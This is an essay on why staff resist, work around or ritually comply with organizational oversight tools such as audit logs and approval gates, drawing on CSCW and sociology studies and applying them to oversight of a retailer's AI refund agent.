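# Why oversight tools for AI are resisted or gamed inside organizations, and how to design ones people use

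## What oversight tools record, block and ask for

An oversight tool is a system that records work, blocks it or asks someone to approve it, so that an organization can hold a person to account for what happened. Hospitals, factories, trucking companies and government offices used such tools long before AI. Companies now attach them to AI agents, which don't only answer questions but also act through other software, for example by sending messages, editing files or moving money. An agent can take thousands of actions in a day and nobody watches most of them, so the company needs to be able to see what the agent did, stop it and find out who is responsible. Whether the tools make this possible depends largely on the company's staff, who often ignore them, work around them or fill them in for show, and usually have reasons for doing so.

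Imagine an online retailer whose AI agent handles complaints and issues refunds. The retailer might well use all of the following.

An audit log records each action, when it happened, and which person or system took it, so that others can inspect it later. The retailer's log has lines such as "refund of $40, order 7713, issued by the agent at 14:02".

An approval gate is a point where work stops until a person or a program allows it to continue. For example, an AI agent might issue refunds of up to $200 on its own, but a supervisor must approve anything larger.

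Action tracking continuously measures what staff or AI systems do, and managers usually see the results as counts or dashboards. A screen at the retailer shows refunds per hour, the share of refunds the agent handled without help, and how many requests each supervisor cleared.

A gate can prevent a bad refund, but it adds delay. A log doesn't prevent anything by itself and is useful only if somebody reads it. A count shows that the agent issued 900 refunds yesterday, but not whether the customers deserved them. Companies tend to connect these tools, so that a supervisor's click at the gate is recorded in the log and adds one to the count on the dashboard. Even if the supervisor clicks carelessly, the log records an approval and the dashboard counts it as productivity.

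### The people around the tool

Each of these tools involves a person whose conduct it records, a person who makes the entries or gives the approvals, a person who reads the result, and an outsider to whom the organization answers. The retailer's log lists the agent's actions, but in effect it records the conduct of the support manager who set the agent up, since the manager is the one who could be fired over a bad refund. A supervisor approves the large refunds, and an internal auditor is supposed to read the log. The outsiders are the card company and the consumer regulator, who see only what the retailer shows them.

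One person can hold two of these places. The supervisor's approvals carry her name, so she is on record too. An employee who reports his own mistake is providing evidence against himself, and whether he reports it honestly will depend largely on who reads the report and what that reader can do to him. There may also be no reader, as when a company keeps a log because a regulator requires it and nobody inside the company opens it.

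### Extra work for one person, benefit for another

*Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) is an early account of why people abandon such systems. It covers office software for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), which groups use together, such as shared calendars and project trackers. Companies had spent heavily on this software for years and gained little from it.

The simplest of his examples is the automatic meeting scheduler. Someone who wants a meeting lists the participants, and the program searches their electronic calendars for an hour when all are free. This works only if everyone keeps a calendar, but mainly managers did, because they had secretaries to do it. The program treated everyone else as always free and booked meetings on top of their other commitments. The manager who called the meeting stood to gain, while the subordinates would have had to maintain a calendar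 they had no other use for. This is work-benefit disparity, in which the people who must do the extra work for a system are not the people who gain from it.

Companies kept building group systems that nobody would use, and Grudin blamed the intuition of the managers who made the decisions. Managers can judge a word processor fairly well by trying it, since other users will do much the same things with it. But when they consider a group system, they picture their own use, see the benefit, and overlook the typing that others will have to do. Developers of project management software, for instance, focused on displays for the project manager, although the software depended on everyone else to keep the data current.

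Companies also learned little from the failures, because group systems are hard to evaluate. A company can usually tell that a system has failed, but finding out why is much harder. A researcher can watch one person use a spreadsheet for an hour in a laboratory and see most of what matters. But how a group takes to a system depends on motives, rank and office politics, which take days or weeks to play out and can't be reproduced in a laboratory.

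Oversight tools are a nearly pure case of the disparity, because the reader or outsider gets the benefit while the people whose conduct is on record do the work. Unlike with the meeting scheduler, an honest entry can also hurt the person who makes it. Grudin describes a work management system in which an employee who reported a "priority problem" began to receive automatic requests for progress reports, to be forwarded to the chief executive. Employees stopped reporting problems. The system detected that they had stopped using it and alerted the administrator, who complained. The employees then wrote programs that periodically opened files and changed the dates, which stopped the alerts. The company eventually withdrew the system. Grudin heard the story from an acquaintance and names neither the company nor the year, so it illustrates how this can happen but not how often it does.

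He doubted that management could simply order people to do the extra work, because an organization will rewrite job descriptions for a large, expensive system but not for every small program. He thought it better to reduce the extra work, reward it, or give everyone some direct benefit. He acknowledged that resentment can fade. Programmers who had never documented their code might have objected when a company first required it, but by 1988 many had learned to treat documentation as part of the job.

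The meeting scheduler later caught on. Grudin and Palen (1995), in *Why Groupware Succeeds*, interviewed staff at two large organizations and found that nearly everyone used schedulers, though management hadn't required it. They credited ease of use, versatile features, a shared infrastructure and growing peer pressure. The 1988 argument can still hold, because much of the disparity disappears when a calendar is easy to keep and useful to the person who keeps it.

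The disparity between who does the work and who benefits has not disappeared everywhere. In *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, Duckert and Bjørn spent part of 2023 observing departments at two companies, one in financial IT and one in entertainment. In meetings where some people sat together and others joined remotely, a few people in the room did the extra work of making the technology function for the rest. Two companies are a small sample, but the finding suggests that the disparity is tied to particular tasks and can reappear inside software that everybody uses.

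### Failure without disparity

A system can fail even when its burdens and benefits fall equally on everyone. M. Lynne Markus and Terry Connolly showed this in 1990 with a formal model in which each user's net benefit depends on what the other users do. Grudin discussed this four years later in *Groupware and Social Dynamics* as a problem separate from his own.

In a hypothetical team, five engineers share a log of mistakes their AI agent has made. An entry takes ten minutes to write and later saves each of the five, including the writer, four minutes. If all five write one entry, each spends ten minutes and saves twenty, a net gain of ten. But an engineer who writes nothing while the other four write saves sixteen minutes and spends none. Whatever the others do, writing an entry leaves an engineer six minutes worse off, so each does best by leaving it to the others. If they all do this,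 the log stays empty and nobody saves any time. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone than if they had cooperated.

A related problem is critical mass. Some systems would benefit every user once enough people joined, but early users get little benefit and may give up before then. Grudin describes a company's voice messaging system that failed at first because people left messages for colleagues who did not use it. Top management then removed the receptionists who had been taking messages, which left no alternative, and even some early critics came to appreciate the system.

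The two problems call for different remedies. If the problem is a lack of critical mass, one firm push may be enough, because people will want to stay once others have joined. In a prisoner's dilemma, people are always tempted to leave the work to others, so the pressure or reward has to be permanent. A rule that two people must approve a risky action can create the same temptation. Careful reading takes effort from the reviewer who does it but protects both reviewers, so each may rely on the other to do it.

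### Records kept for outsiders

Grudin's managers wanted their systems to work and misjudged what that would take. Sociologists had already described procedures that can be useful to management even though they barely affect the work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many formal procedures because law, professional opinion and the public regard them as proper. These procedures give an organization legitimacy, which helps it get resources and gives it some protection against charges of negligence, whether or not the work improves.

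Such rules are too general to fit particular tasks, so following them to the letter gets in the way of the work. Strict inspection would not help, since it "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Instead, the organization keeps the formal procedure for outsiders to see and does its daily work differently, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspection into a ceremony, and people inside and outside assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Management therefore doesn't see an unread audit log as a failure, because the company only needs the log to exist when the regulator asks for it.

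Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be strongest where outsiders cannot easily judge the product, as with an education, which is much harder for a customer to inspect than a car. Their article is theoretical and illustrates its propositions without testing them. It does explain why a company might keep paying for a tool that nobody uses, which Grudin's account leaves open.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics and a former auditor, had a similar suspicion about auditing. In *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997), he argued that governments and the public expect more from audits than audits can deliver. They may want to know whether an organization does its work well, but an auditor often cannot observe the work, and there may be no agreed measure of its quality. The auditor can check whether the organization has a system of controls and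 whether the paperwork shows that the system ran. So the organization builds a system that an auditor can check, the auditor certifies the system, and readers of the certificate take it as assurance about the work. *In checking, we trust* (1997), a review in Times Higher Education, quotes the book as saying that efficiency and effectiveness are "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself". In British universities, one of Power's examples, activities with no performance measure, such as editing books and reviewing colleagues' work, lost official value once the government began to assess research.

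The retailer's log would let an auditor confirm that a supervisor approved all 3,000 refunds above $200, but it doesn't record whether the supervisor read any of them.

Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses three criticisms of the book: that it relies too heavily on Britain, that it selects cases where the effects it describes had already appeared, and that it doesn't explain why auditing keeps spreading. The second seems the most serious, because a collection of failures cannot show how common failure is. The same limit applies to Grudin's examples. To explain the spread of auditing, Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, proposed that people who regularly produce audit trails come to treat the resulting figures as plain facts, which makes them inclined to produce more. He also denied that auditing necessarily corrupts what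 it measures. Records can make a value such as diversity or sustainability visible inside an organization when it otherwise would not be.

### Refusal, workaround, ritual and falsification

Staff who cannot or will not use a tool as its designers intended may refuse openly. The retailer's supervisor tells her manager that she won't use the approval screen because it takes too long. This is awkward, but the manager can see the gap in the record and argue with her about her refusal.

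More often people find a workaround, an informal practice that gets the job done despite the tool or appears to comply with it without doing what it requires. For example, a support worker has the agent pay a $350 refund as two refunds of $175, so the gate doesn't stop either payment, and the log accurately records both.

Ritual compliance means producing the record or approval that a rule requires without doing the check it is supposed to reflect. For example, a supervisor might approve forty requests in a minute and still have a complete log. Even a very high approval rate (the share of requests she approves) wouldn't show that she skipped the checks, since most requests may deserve approval. Her catch rate, the share of bad requests she stops, would be much better evidence of whether she is checking.

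Falsification is entering something one knows to be untrue, as when the supervisor writes "called customer, confirmed damage" without calling. It can overlap with the other responses. The date-changing programs in Grudin's story were a workaround, but they were also falsification because the new dates implied work that nobody had done. Falsification still seems worth distinguishing from ritual compliance. A supervisor who clicks through forty requests may do so because her manager allows her only a minute for them, and a company that treats her as a liar will probably leave that time limit in place.

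People sometimes need workarounds to handle cases that the writers of general rules did not foresee, though some workarounds deserve their bad name among people who design controls. Duckert and Bjørn, reviewing decades of research on cooperative work, note that such work very seldom follows the prescribed workflow. For example, the way hospital staff allocate beds can differ greatly from the official process. Meyer and Rowan observed that committed employees coordinate informally, often against the rules, and that this keeps the work running.

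Suppose the retailer's approval screen is down on a Saturday and a customer is owed $600. The supervisor hears the facts by phone, agrees to the refund, and enters the approval on Monday with a note of what happened. This breaks the procedure but still serves its purpose, because someone with authority examined the request before the money moved and a later reader can find out who. The split refund provides neither that review nor that record. But if phone approvals keep the refunds moving, nobody in charge may learn that the screen fails on Saturdays, and colleagues who pick up the habit may in time skip the call and make only the Monday entry.

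## Two early office systems: tracking promises and centralizing accounts

The Coordinator was a message system that companies ran on personal computers in the 1980s. It worked much like email but also tracked who had asked whom for what, and who had promised to do it. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Fernando Flores, whose company sold the program, based it on a theory of language.

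The philosopher J. L. Austin began speech act theory with the observation that people do things by speaking, and John Searle later classified these acts. Someone who says "I promise to pay you on Friday" has made a promise, and the listener can hold them to it. The exact words matter less than how people take them. "It's cold in here" can be a remark about the weather or a request to shut the window, and a nod can be a promise. Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988) argued in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* that organizations work through requests and promises, and that managers could cope better with complicated projects if a program tracked those requests and promises.

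Senders specified what their messages meant, since the program didn't interpret them. Suppose Maria needs a financial report from Tom before a meeting on Thursday. She picks "Request" from a menu, types what she wants, and can add deadlines for his answer and for the work, as well as a date for an alert. Tom's menu lets him promise, decline, make a counter-offer or report that he has already done it. He can also send a free-form note or commit to answering by a certain day. If he picks "Promise", the program writes "I promise to do as you request" for him. The next time he opens the menu, "Decline" is gone, and he can only report that he has finished, cancel his promise, or send a note or an interim report.

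| Step | On record about Maria | On record about Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | She wants an answer by Tuesday and the report by Thursday | He owes an answer by Tuesday |
| Promised | She is waiting for the report | He has committed himself to Thursday |
| Reported done | She has yet to accept the report | He says he has finished |
| Accepted | She has declared the request fulfilled | He owes nothing more |

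Both can call up a list of the promises they have made, the answers they are waiting for and the commitments due that day. But the record contains only what each person declared, so, like the retailer's log, it can't show whether Maria read the report before she accepted it.

Flores and colleagues said that users didn't experience the labels as extra work, since picking a label saved them some typing. And because both parties could use the lists, The Coordinator had less of the work-benefit disparity that made the meeting scheduler fail. Its drawbacks were mostly social. People often prefer to be vague, as when a host looks at his watch and tidies his desk instead of asking a visitor to leave. With The Coordinator, it was hard to make a tentative suggestion and see how a colleague reacted, because every message was either a request or visibly something else. The designers acknowledged that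 the free-form option didn't fully solve this, since recipients could take a free-form message to mean that the sender wasn't asking for anything. The programmers who adapted the system for Italy were told to avoid the Italian word for "request", because "Only the government requests. Other people 'invite.'"

### How users received it

The evidence here is thin. Flores and colleagues reported that new users sometimes found the system regimented, and that critics called programs of this kind "missionary software". They also observed that the system worked best where people felt secure in their position and knew which requests they could decline without harm. Without that security the record is much less useful, because if Tom can't safely refuse his boss, his "promise" shows only that his boss asked.

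Winograd and Flores reported in a 1986 book that people managing large software projects with the system credited it with big gains in productivity. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, cites less flattering field reports by Johnson and colleagues (1986) and by Bullen and Bennett, in *Groupware in practice* (1990), in which users took up some parts of the system and ignored others as it suited them. The evidence here is limited to the impressions of the people who designed and sold the program and a critic's one-sentence summary. Neither source shows whether people kept more of their promises after the system arrived, which would be the most useful thing to know.

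### Who gets to say what counts as a request

Users may ignore half of a system because they are lazy or badly trained, or because the system is badly designed. Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, suggested that they may also be resisting control by refusing to use the system's categories, since whoever defines the categories in which people must describe their work gains some control over them.

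She took the idea from a 1966 lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks about teenagers and their cars. Adults categorize these kids as "teenagers" and believe they know what teenagers are like. The kids call themselves "hotrodders" instead, and decide among themselves who counts as one and what a hotrodder may do to a car. Sacks called this a revolutionary category, because the kids had taken back the power to define and judge themselves.

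Suchman thought The Coordinator moved that power in the other direction. Staff had to restate their dealings with each other in the designers' vocabulary, and the program kept a record that colleagues and managers could use to hold them to account. She called such systems "technologies of accountability", meaning systems that document the actions for which people are answerable. She compared them to a bookkeeper's ledger, which records accounts paid and those still outstanding.

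Suchman also objected that the categories don't fit the way people talk. Researchers who study recorded conversations have found that the listener's response helps shape what a speaker means, so a sender can't always label a message correctly in advance. Her other objection was that the designers promised relief from a "panicked, confused atmosphere" yet said the system worked best where authority was already clear. She concluded that it was a tool for reproducing whatever order an organization already had.

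Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, called the ledger comparison "quite apt" and used it to argue the opposite. When his grandfather started a small business early in the century, he kept the money from sales in his pocket and paid for purchases out of it. This worked well enough with an employee or two. As the business grew, he needed to know how much had come in and for what, and the tax authorities wanted more than his memory of it. A firm with 10,000 employees around the world can't run on personal acquaintance. If every office invented its own bookkeeping, nobody could match one set of accounts against another or carry through a deal. Winograd thought that large organizations likewise need explicit records of requests and promises in a shared form, and that the open question is how to impose that form appropriately.

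He also thought Suchman had mistaken a recording structure for a theory of human behavior. Rudolf Laban's dance notation, for example, doesn't capture everything about a dance or prevent people from studying dance in other ways. Programs can only work with explicit categories, so their builders have to choose some. Those categories should be judged by how well they work in practice, and he denied that any such scheme could fully account for what people do.

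The reply seems right about the need for shared records, but a point in the designers' own article weakens the bookkeeping analogy. Flores and colleagues wrote that the label on a message is part of its meaning, and that having to ask "Am I making a request here?" changes the situation. The grandfather writes down a sale after the customer has paid and left, whereas Tom sees that Maria has labeled her message a request, and the label affects what he thinks she is doing. The Coordinator therefore altered the exchanges it recorded, so users could reasonably object to it even if they had nothing against records.

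### What the two sides conceded

Winograd conceded that explicit records of commitments suit some settings better than others. In his own experience, the approach had worked much better with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than with researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. His rule of thumb was that people tend to welcome explicit structure when it replaces a jumble of paper forms and resent it when it replaces ordinary email. He agreed that the people who do the work must help design the categories, and that it is dangerous to believe that any record captures what matters to people in a situation.

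The journal that printed his reply also published twelve commentaries, and Suchman (1995) answered them together in *Speech Acts and Voices*. She granted that her critique rested on what the designers had written and that she had not studied anyone using the program. She objected to the designers presenting a manager's view of what was wrong in offices as if everyone shared it, though she didn't consider a managerial view oppressive in itself. She accepted that categories can help people as well as constrain them, and agreed that only a study of a particular system in use can show who is helped and who is constrained. One commentator had predicted that people would judge such systems on performance, not politics. She answered that somebody has to decide what counts as good performance, and that people in the same organization want different things.

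Both sides concede that records are useful and that staff should help design them, so a study showing that staff prefer categories they helped to write would not settle the dispute. A better test would use settings where the two views predict different results. On Winograd's rule of thumb, staff whose work already runs on forms should accept a system like this even when management imposes it. If Suchman is right, they should resist it whenever the record gives others power over them. Researchers could also use the system's own data to count how often people decline requests from their superiors and how often superiors decline requests from them. If subordinates almost never decline, their promises are closer to acknowledgements of orders. Neither Winograd nor Suchman offers such counts, though researchers did later observe a print shop whose contract required it to log its work. Evidence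 could not resolve the whole disagreement, since Suchman said that even if such a system did regulate work effectively, she would still ask whose interests it served.

Mark Ackerman, a researcher in the same field, summarized two decades of such difficulties in *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW* (2000). People make exceptions, leave things unsaid and adjust what they reveal depending on who is listening, but software needs roles, rules and categories fixed in advance. Ackerman called the distance between what designers know people need and what they can build the social-technical gap. He didn't expect it to close soon, and recommended looking for approximations that work well enough and have known drawbacks. The online retailer's approval screen has the same gap. A supervisor may think that a refund is fair but that the AI agent granted it for a bad reason, and the screen offers her only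 "approve" and "reject". A comment box would let her explain, but someone would have to read the comments because the dashboard can't count them.

### A financial system that accountants fought

Winograd chose bookkeeping as an example of a discipline that sensible people accept. The accountants in one of the best-known studies of resistance to an office system did not object to bookkeeping itself, but they fought for years over where the accounts should be kept.

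*Power, Politics, and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1983) used the case to compare three explanations of why people resist management information systems (MIS), which supply managers with data about the business. An earlier working paper with the same title (Markus, 1980) describes the case in more detail. The company, which Markus calls Golden Triangle, made chemicals and energy products and had sales of more than $3 billion. Each division had its own accountants, who stored their transactions however they liked and sent summaries to the corporate accountants at headquarters. The divisional accountants had a good deal of discretion and could account for anything unusual before their own general manager or headquarters saw the figures.

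The Financial Information System (FIS) ended that arrangement. Divisional accountants now entered every transaction under a 24-digit code into a single database that headquarters controlled. The program produced the summaries, and corporate accountants could look into any division's transactions at any time.

The largest division began using FIS in January 1975, and by October one of its accountants had written a memo complaining that FIS brought them little benefit. All the major divisions had joined by the end of that year. Joining was voluntary in name, but a division that held out had to supply the same information by hand. One division kept its old ledgers alongside FIS for two years, though this doubled the work of recording data. Whenever the two differed, the division insisted that the ledgers were right, and it stopped only when someone carried the ledgers away. In August 1977 the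 accountant who had written the first memo wrote again that FIS had become "a system that is running people". Markus also found some evidence that divisions fudged their data. The corporate accountants were delighted with FIS and surprised by the "troublemakers" in the divisions.

The first of her three explanations is that people resist a system because of their own traits, such as a dislike of change or a distrust of computers. A manager who believes this will try to persuade, retrain or replace them. But at Golden Triangle, the accountants in the divisions resisted the system while those at headquarters did not, and it is unlikely that all the stubborn ones happened to work in the divisions.

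The second explanation is that the system is bad, which was true of FIS but doesn't fully explain the resistance. FIS often broke down and its reports came late, while the deadlines for closing the monthly books didn't change. An accountant could enter a transaction, learn a week later that the account didn't exist in the system, and then have to reconstruct the entry. These problems could also explain why the divisions and headquarters reacted differently, because the divisions did all the data entry while headquarters got consolidated accounts and tax accounting with no extra effort. But if the problems were the only cause, repairs should have ended the resistance. By March 1978 the company had moved FIS to a larger computer, cut the breakdowns to an acceptable level and made data entry simpler. When Markus collected her data about a year later, the divisions were still resisting.

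Her third explanation is that resistance comes from the interaction between a system's design and the distribution of power in the organization. Control over data is a source of power because other people depend on whoever has it. FIS moved that control from the divisional accountants to the corporate accountants, so the divisional accountants resisted and the corporate accountants were pleased. The two groups could both have been acting reasonably, and the same program might have met no resistance in a company that had always kept its accounts at headquarters. Markus judged this explanation the best of the three for people introducing such systems, because it lets them predict who will object before they install anything.

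The project's history supports Markus's explanation. The head of corporate accounting had little authority over the divisions and got his information through a rival, the controller for the chemical divisions. Several people told Markus that he had started FIS to find out what the divisions were really doing. His staff and the data processing department designed it without asking the divisional accountants for anything until 1974, when it was time to load the data. Markus argued that this lack of consultation itself needs explaining, though some researchers would treat it as the cause of the divisions' resistance. People who intend to take control from others, she wrote, have an obvious reason not to invite them to the design meetings.

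These findings still call for caution. She calls the evidence from her cases "little more than suggestive", and she reconstructed the events afterwards from interviews and documents. The test by repair is also less conclusive than it looks. In 1979 the divisions' remaining objection was to using FIS to analyze the profit on each product. One accountant complained that this would mean entering every transaction under one of a thousand commodity codes, when the division already had a report that did the job with no extra work. He may have been defending his territory, but he was also describing a lot of extra data entry, which the repairs had not reduced.

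A second case in the working paper raises the same doubt. A manufacturer introduced a system that showed division headquarters, and a sister plant that depended on timely deliveries, how far a plant called Athens was behind schedule. Athens kept using its own system and updated the new one carelessly, for appearances. In 1978 a programmer changed the software so that each inventory entry went into the headquarters database first and from there into Athens's old programs. Headquarters got its data, Athens kept its reports, and the staff hardly noticed the change, except that they had to update daily. Athens then declined to use the system's production plan until 1979, when business picked up and its production controllers could no longer keep the schedule in their heads. These were mostly the same people, so a fixed dislike of computers can't explain why they began using it. Markus says the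 system now gave them power because it helped them cope with uncertainty, but one could equally say it had become useful to them. If "power" covers both, it is hard to think of a result that would count against the theory. Her explanation is stronger for Golden Triangle, where anyone could have listed the winners and losers from the design alone.

The company had bought a ready-made package that would have standardized the summaries and left each division with its own data. The team spent more than two years modifying it, and chose to replace the divisional databases with a single corporate one. The unmodified package would probably have caused less conflict, but it would have left headquarters dependent on summaries it didn't trust. That distrust was perhaps justified, since one divisional accountant admitted that "maybe there was some withholding of data on our side".

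## A print shop required by contract to log its work

In the 1990s several UK government organizations put their in-house printing out to tender, and a printing firm with more than 2,000 staff won some of the contracts. Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995), who call the firm Establishment Printers, studied three of its sites in *Workflow From Within and Without*. Two were in the north of England and one was in London, and all three served a government body they call the Department. The contract required the firm to run a computer system that recorded shop-floor work as it happened, and to bring reports from it to a monthly audit meeting. Unlike at Golden Triangle, where headquarters demanded the data, the demand here came from a customer, and the firm could not drop the system without breaking its contract.

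### How the printers kept work moving

The sites had little control over when jobs came in. Customers at the counter wanted their copies the same day, most other work was due in ten days, and urgent orders could arrive without warning. The staff tried to spread the work evenly, so that nobody stood idle while a colleague was overloaded and no single job took up the whole shop.

Each job traveled in a clear jacket with a docket, a copy of the order listing what the customer wanted. Jobs sat in the operators' in-trays with the earliest deadline on top, but operators seldom worked straight down the pile. The newer digital machines could scan one job while printing another, so an operator might pull out a run of several thousand plain copies, start it, and scan and clean up a few short, fiddly jobs while it printed. Long runs were also useful at lunchtime, because one operator could start a run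 and another, back from a break, could finish it.

Staff often started jobs before the paperwork arrived, which Bowers and colleagues call "jumping the gun". If the covers and standard opening pages of a monthly report hadn't changed, operators could print them before the contents came in. Some customers phoned to ask for more copies of a document the shop already had on file, and someone filled in the order form afterwards.

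Operators also helped each other without anyone arranging it. They could see one another across the floor, and they knew the machines well enough to hear from a change in pitch that a paper tray was nearly empty, so whoever was nearby could fill it. At one of the northern sites, they passed work to Mary, who ran the counter. The office gave her simple, non-urgent jobs she could put down whenever a customer came in. Operators could see through a large window whether she was free, and they could often hand over a job with a glance and a nod.

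### What the keypads could not record

The new system put keypads around the shop floor and connected them to a database in the office. Office staff registered each job, which gave it a number. An operator starting a process, such as copying or binding, keyed in who she was and the job number. When she finished, she entered both again, along with the materials she had used and wasted. The firm mainly needed reports that would justify its charges to the Department, but it also hoped for other benefits, including up-to-date stock figures and a live view of all three sites.

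The software treated a print job as a series of processes, each of which had to end before the next began. Each process had one operator, who could do only one at a time. These rules conflicted with most of the ways the printers kept work moving.

An operator who started a job before it was registered had no job number to enter, so she could not log the work. She could write the details down for someone to enter later, but until then the stock figures and the live view would be wrong. If nobody entered them, the firm would be charging the Department for work missing from the firm's own records. At the counter, staff were supposed to register each job before they made the copies, while the customer waited. They could have registered all the counter work as one rolling job, but then the firm could not have billed each customer separately.

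The rule that operators could log only one process at a time caused trouble on the digital machines. Once an operator had logged a long run, she could not log the scanning she did while it printed. She could do the two jobs one after the other, which would slow her down, or keep scanning during the run and leave the scanning off the record. But scanning took a lot of labor, and the firm particularly wanted to list it on the bill.

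The software also couldn't show several people sharing a process. On a big job, one operator might refill the paper while another unloaded the copies and a third scanned the next ten pages. They had to decide among themselves who would be logged as doing the job, which could make the other two look idle. If a colleague took over a machine at lunchtime, he had to log the work under the first operator's name, so the record showed her working through her break.

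In *Disempowerment and Resistance in the Print Industry*, a later paper on the same firm, Button, Mason and Sharrock explain that operators now had to answer for any wasted paper or repeated jams logged under their identity number, even when someone else had used it. This made them warier of working on each other's jobs, so a system meant to document good service discouraged some of the cooperation that produced it.

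Logging also took time, even for small jobs. Two copies took about as long to log as 20,000. A small job on three colors of paper needed about three times as many key presses as a huge one on white. A job with unusual materials and some waste could take several minutes to log, and an operator might do tens of jobs in a day. At two minutes each, logging thirty jobs would take an hour.

### London's workarounds

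The London site used the keypads as best it could, with the help of two software features. The first, called "gang job", let an operator group several jobs and enter one total for each material, which the software then divided equally among the jobs.

Suppose an operator groups eleven jobs. One takes 2 sheets of white paper, another takes 200, and the other nine take 183 between them. One of those nine also needs a blue sheet for its cover. The software divides the totals, 385 white sheets and 1 blue sheet, equally among the jobs, so it records each as having used 35 white sheets and 0.09 of a blue one. The 2-sheet job and the 200-sheet job appear to have used the same amount of paper, and the ten jobs that used only white paper are recorded as using some blue. Bowers and colleagues give this figure, 0.09 sheets of blue on a white-paper job, as an example of the absurd results.

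The totals in such a record are correct, so it would be good enough for reordering paper, but it would be wrong on individual bills, which mattered more to the Department. Staff could therefore use the feature only when several very similar jobs arrived together.

A dashboard for an AI agent could mislead in the same way. If the online retailer's supervisor approves forty refunds as a batch in ten minutes, a dashboard that divides the time equally will show fifteen seconds of review for each. She may have spent eight minutes on one and barely looked at the rest.

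The other feature, "labor charge", let an operator record a second process while the first was still running. She typed in the hours after finishing, so she had to keep her own note of when she started, and nobody in the office could follow the work as it happened. It also made the categories in the database unreliable, because the same scanning job could appear as a timed process or a labor charge depending only on whether another process was already running when she began it.

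London's staff had worked overtime every week since the contract began. In six months they had cleared their in-trays within the working day only once, after the system had been down for three days. This suggests that logging was a large part of the problem, but it is only one episode. Bowers and colleagues give no overtime figures from before the contract or from the northern sites, so it is unclear how much of London's overtime the system caused.

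### The northern sites' paper records

The northern sites tried the same features but gave up on the keypads. Office staff still registered the jobs each morning. The operators then worked as they always had, recording their work on the dockets and adding notes in the jacket where necessary. At the end of the day or the start of the next, one administrator typed all of it into the system, including the counter work.

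This removed much of the work-benefit disparity. Operators no longer had to leave a machine to press keys, and the notes were useful on the shop floor. Button and colleagues report that operators had long kept notes about waste and stoppages on scraps of paper in case a manager asked for an explanation. The typing went to someone who already did office work, though neither paper measures how long it took her.

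In exchange, the firm gave up the live view of its sites and the up-to-date stock figures. The Department probably lost little, since it inspected the reports once a month. It had demanded data captured in real time, but for billing and a monthly meeting it needed only data that was complete and correct by the end of the month.

### Was the northern record false?

The northern record was clearly useful, because it let the firm itemize and justify its charges, and the Department appeared satisfied. Most entries were probably true, because they came from notes operators made on the job. Button and colleagues write that anyone who cared to could easily have checked them, but they don't report that anyone did. Neither paper compares the notes with the work, so the record's accuracy is plausible but untested.

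Some details were probably wrong. Button and colleagues say that the staff used the system to present the work as if the system had organized it. If three people had shared a job, or someone had started it before it had a number, the staff presumably had to tidy up the record to fit the system.

A more serious problem is that the record gave a false impression of how the firm had produced it. The Department did not accept paper records as objective, because operators wrote them about their own work. Staff at the northern sites typed those same records into a database, and the Department received what looked like data a computer had collected automatically. According to Button and colleagues, the staff saw this as a realistic way to keep the shop running and not as a strategy for "bamboozling the Department". That may be a fair account of their motives, but if an operator had padded his hours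 on a docket, the padding would have gone into the database too and looked more trustworthy there than on paper.

The record was therefore adequate for paying routine bills from a supplier the Department trusted, but it would have been a poor check on a dishonest one. Neither paper describes an audit meeting where the reports exposed an overcharge, so there is also no evidence that either way of using the system caught anything.

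People who keep records for a living often complete them late, and Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, argued that this is a normal part of the job. She recorded an accounting clerk and her supervisor dealing with an overdue invoice. The original purchase order was missing. The receiving department had marked all eight items as delivered, but the file showed payment for only two. Then the clerk noticed that one paid invoice was the second page of two, and that its sales tax was too high for the item listed. The missing first page must have covered four other items, so the company had already paid for those too. The supervisor told her to ask the supplier for that page. The office could then pay the overdue invoice as though the file were complete and fill in the gap afterwards.

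Suchman denied that such clerks "fake" orderly records. The files have to make sense to "critical strangers", such as outside auditors, and somebody has to work to make them orderly. This seems right, but the accounting office had an advantage over the northern print shops. Its file was based on papers from the supplier and the receiving department, so a stranger could check the clerk's reasoning against documents she hadn't written. At the print shops, the operators supplied almost all the evidence about their own work.

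Timesheets raise the same issue without the independent papers. *Representing time* describes Brown's three months at Narajo Oil, a British company that shared oil fields with other firms. The partners used timesheets to calculate what they owed each other for staff time. Employees who weren't sure which project to charge sometimes divided the hours equally among several. Staff nearly always recorded seven to eight hours a day, and one man who often worked weekends never recorded that time. Another called his timesheets "sometimes downright incorrect".

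Brown nevertheless considered the timesheets accurate enough for their purpose, which was to divide money fairly among the companies. Nobody had a separate record of the hours worked, so the accountants' checks included whether the average looked reasonable. A timesheet showing a standard day would pass that check however long the person had actually worked. When the company moved the timesheets onto computers, the accountants cited the new controls as evidence of reliability. The software rejected invalid project codes, but it could not detect whether someone had worked on Sunday. Brown's conclusion holds if the errors roughly cancel out. If staff who were unsure tended to favor one project, its partners would overpay, and his study has no data on whether they did. The timesheets would mislead a manager who used them to find out who was overworked.

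### What the printers objected to

Button and colleagues conclude that staff left the keypads unused because they objected to the method of logging, not to having their work logged. They reject the interpretation, which a sociologist might offer, that this was a struggle over control. The operators were enthusiastic about their digital printing machines, so they had no general dislike of new technology. They had little to hide, because the local managers had been operators themselves and already knew how well everyone worked. The managers also helped devise the workaround, which recorded the same sort of information as the keypads.

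This case bears on the argument between Winograd and Suchman over The Coordinator. Winograd's rule of thumb was that people welcome explicit structure when it replaces paper forms. The print shops already used paper forms, and the northern sites went back to them because writing on a docket fitted into the work and using a keypad interrupted it. But the printers didn't resist the recording itself, which counts somewhat against Suchman's concern that staff will resist categories that give other people power over them.

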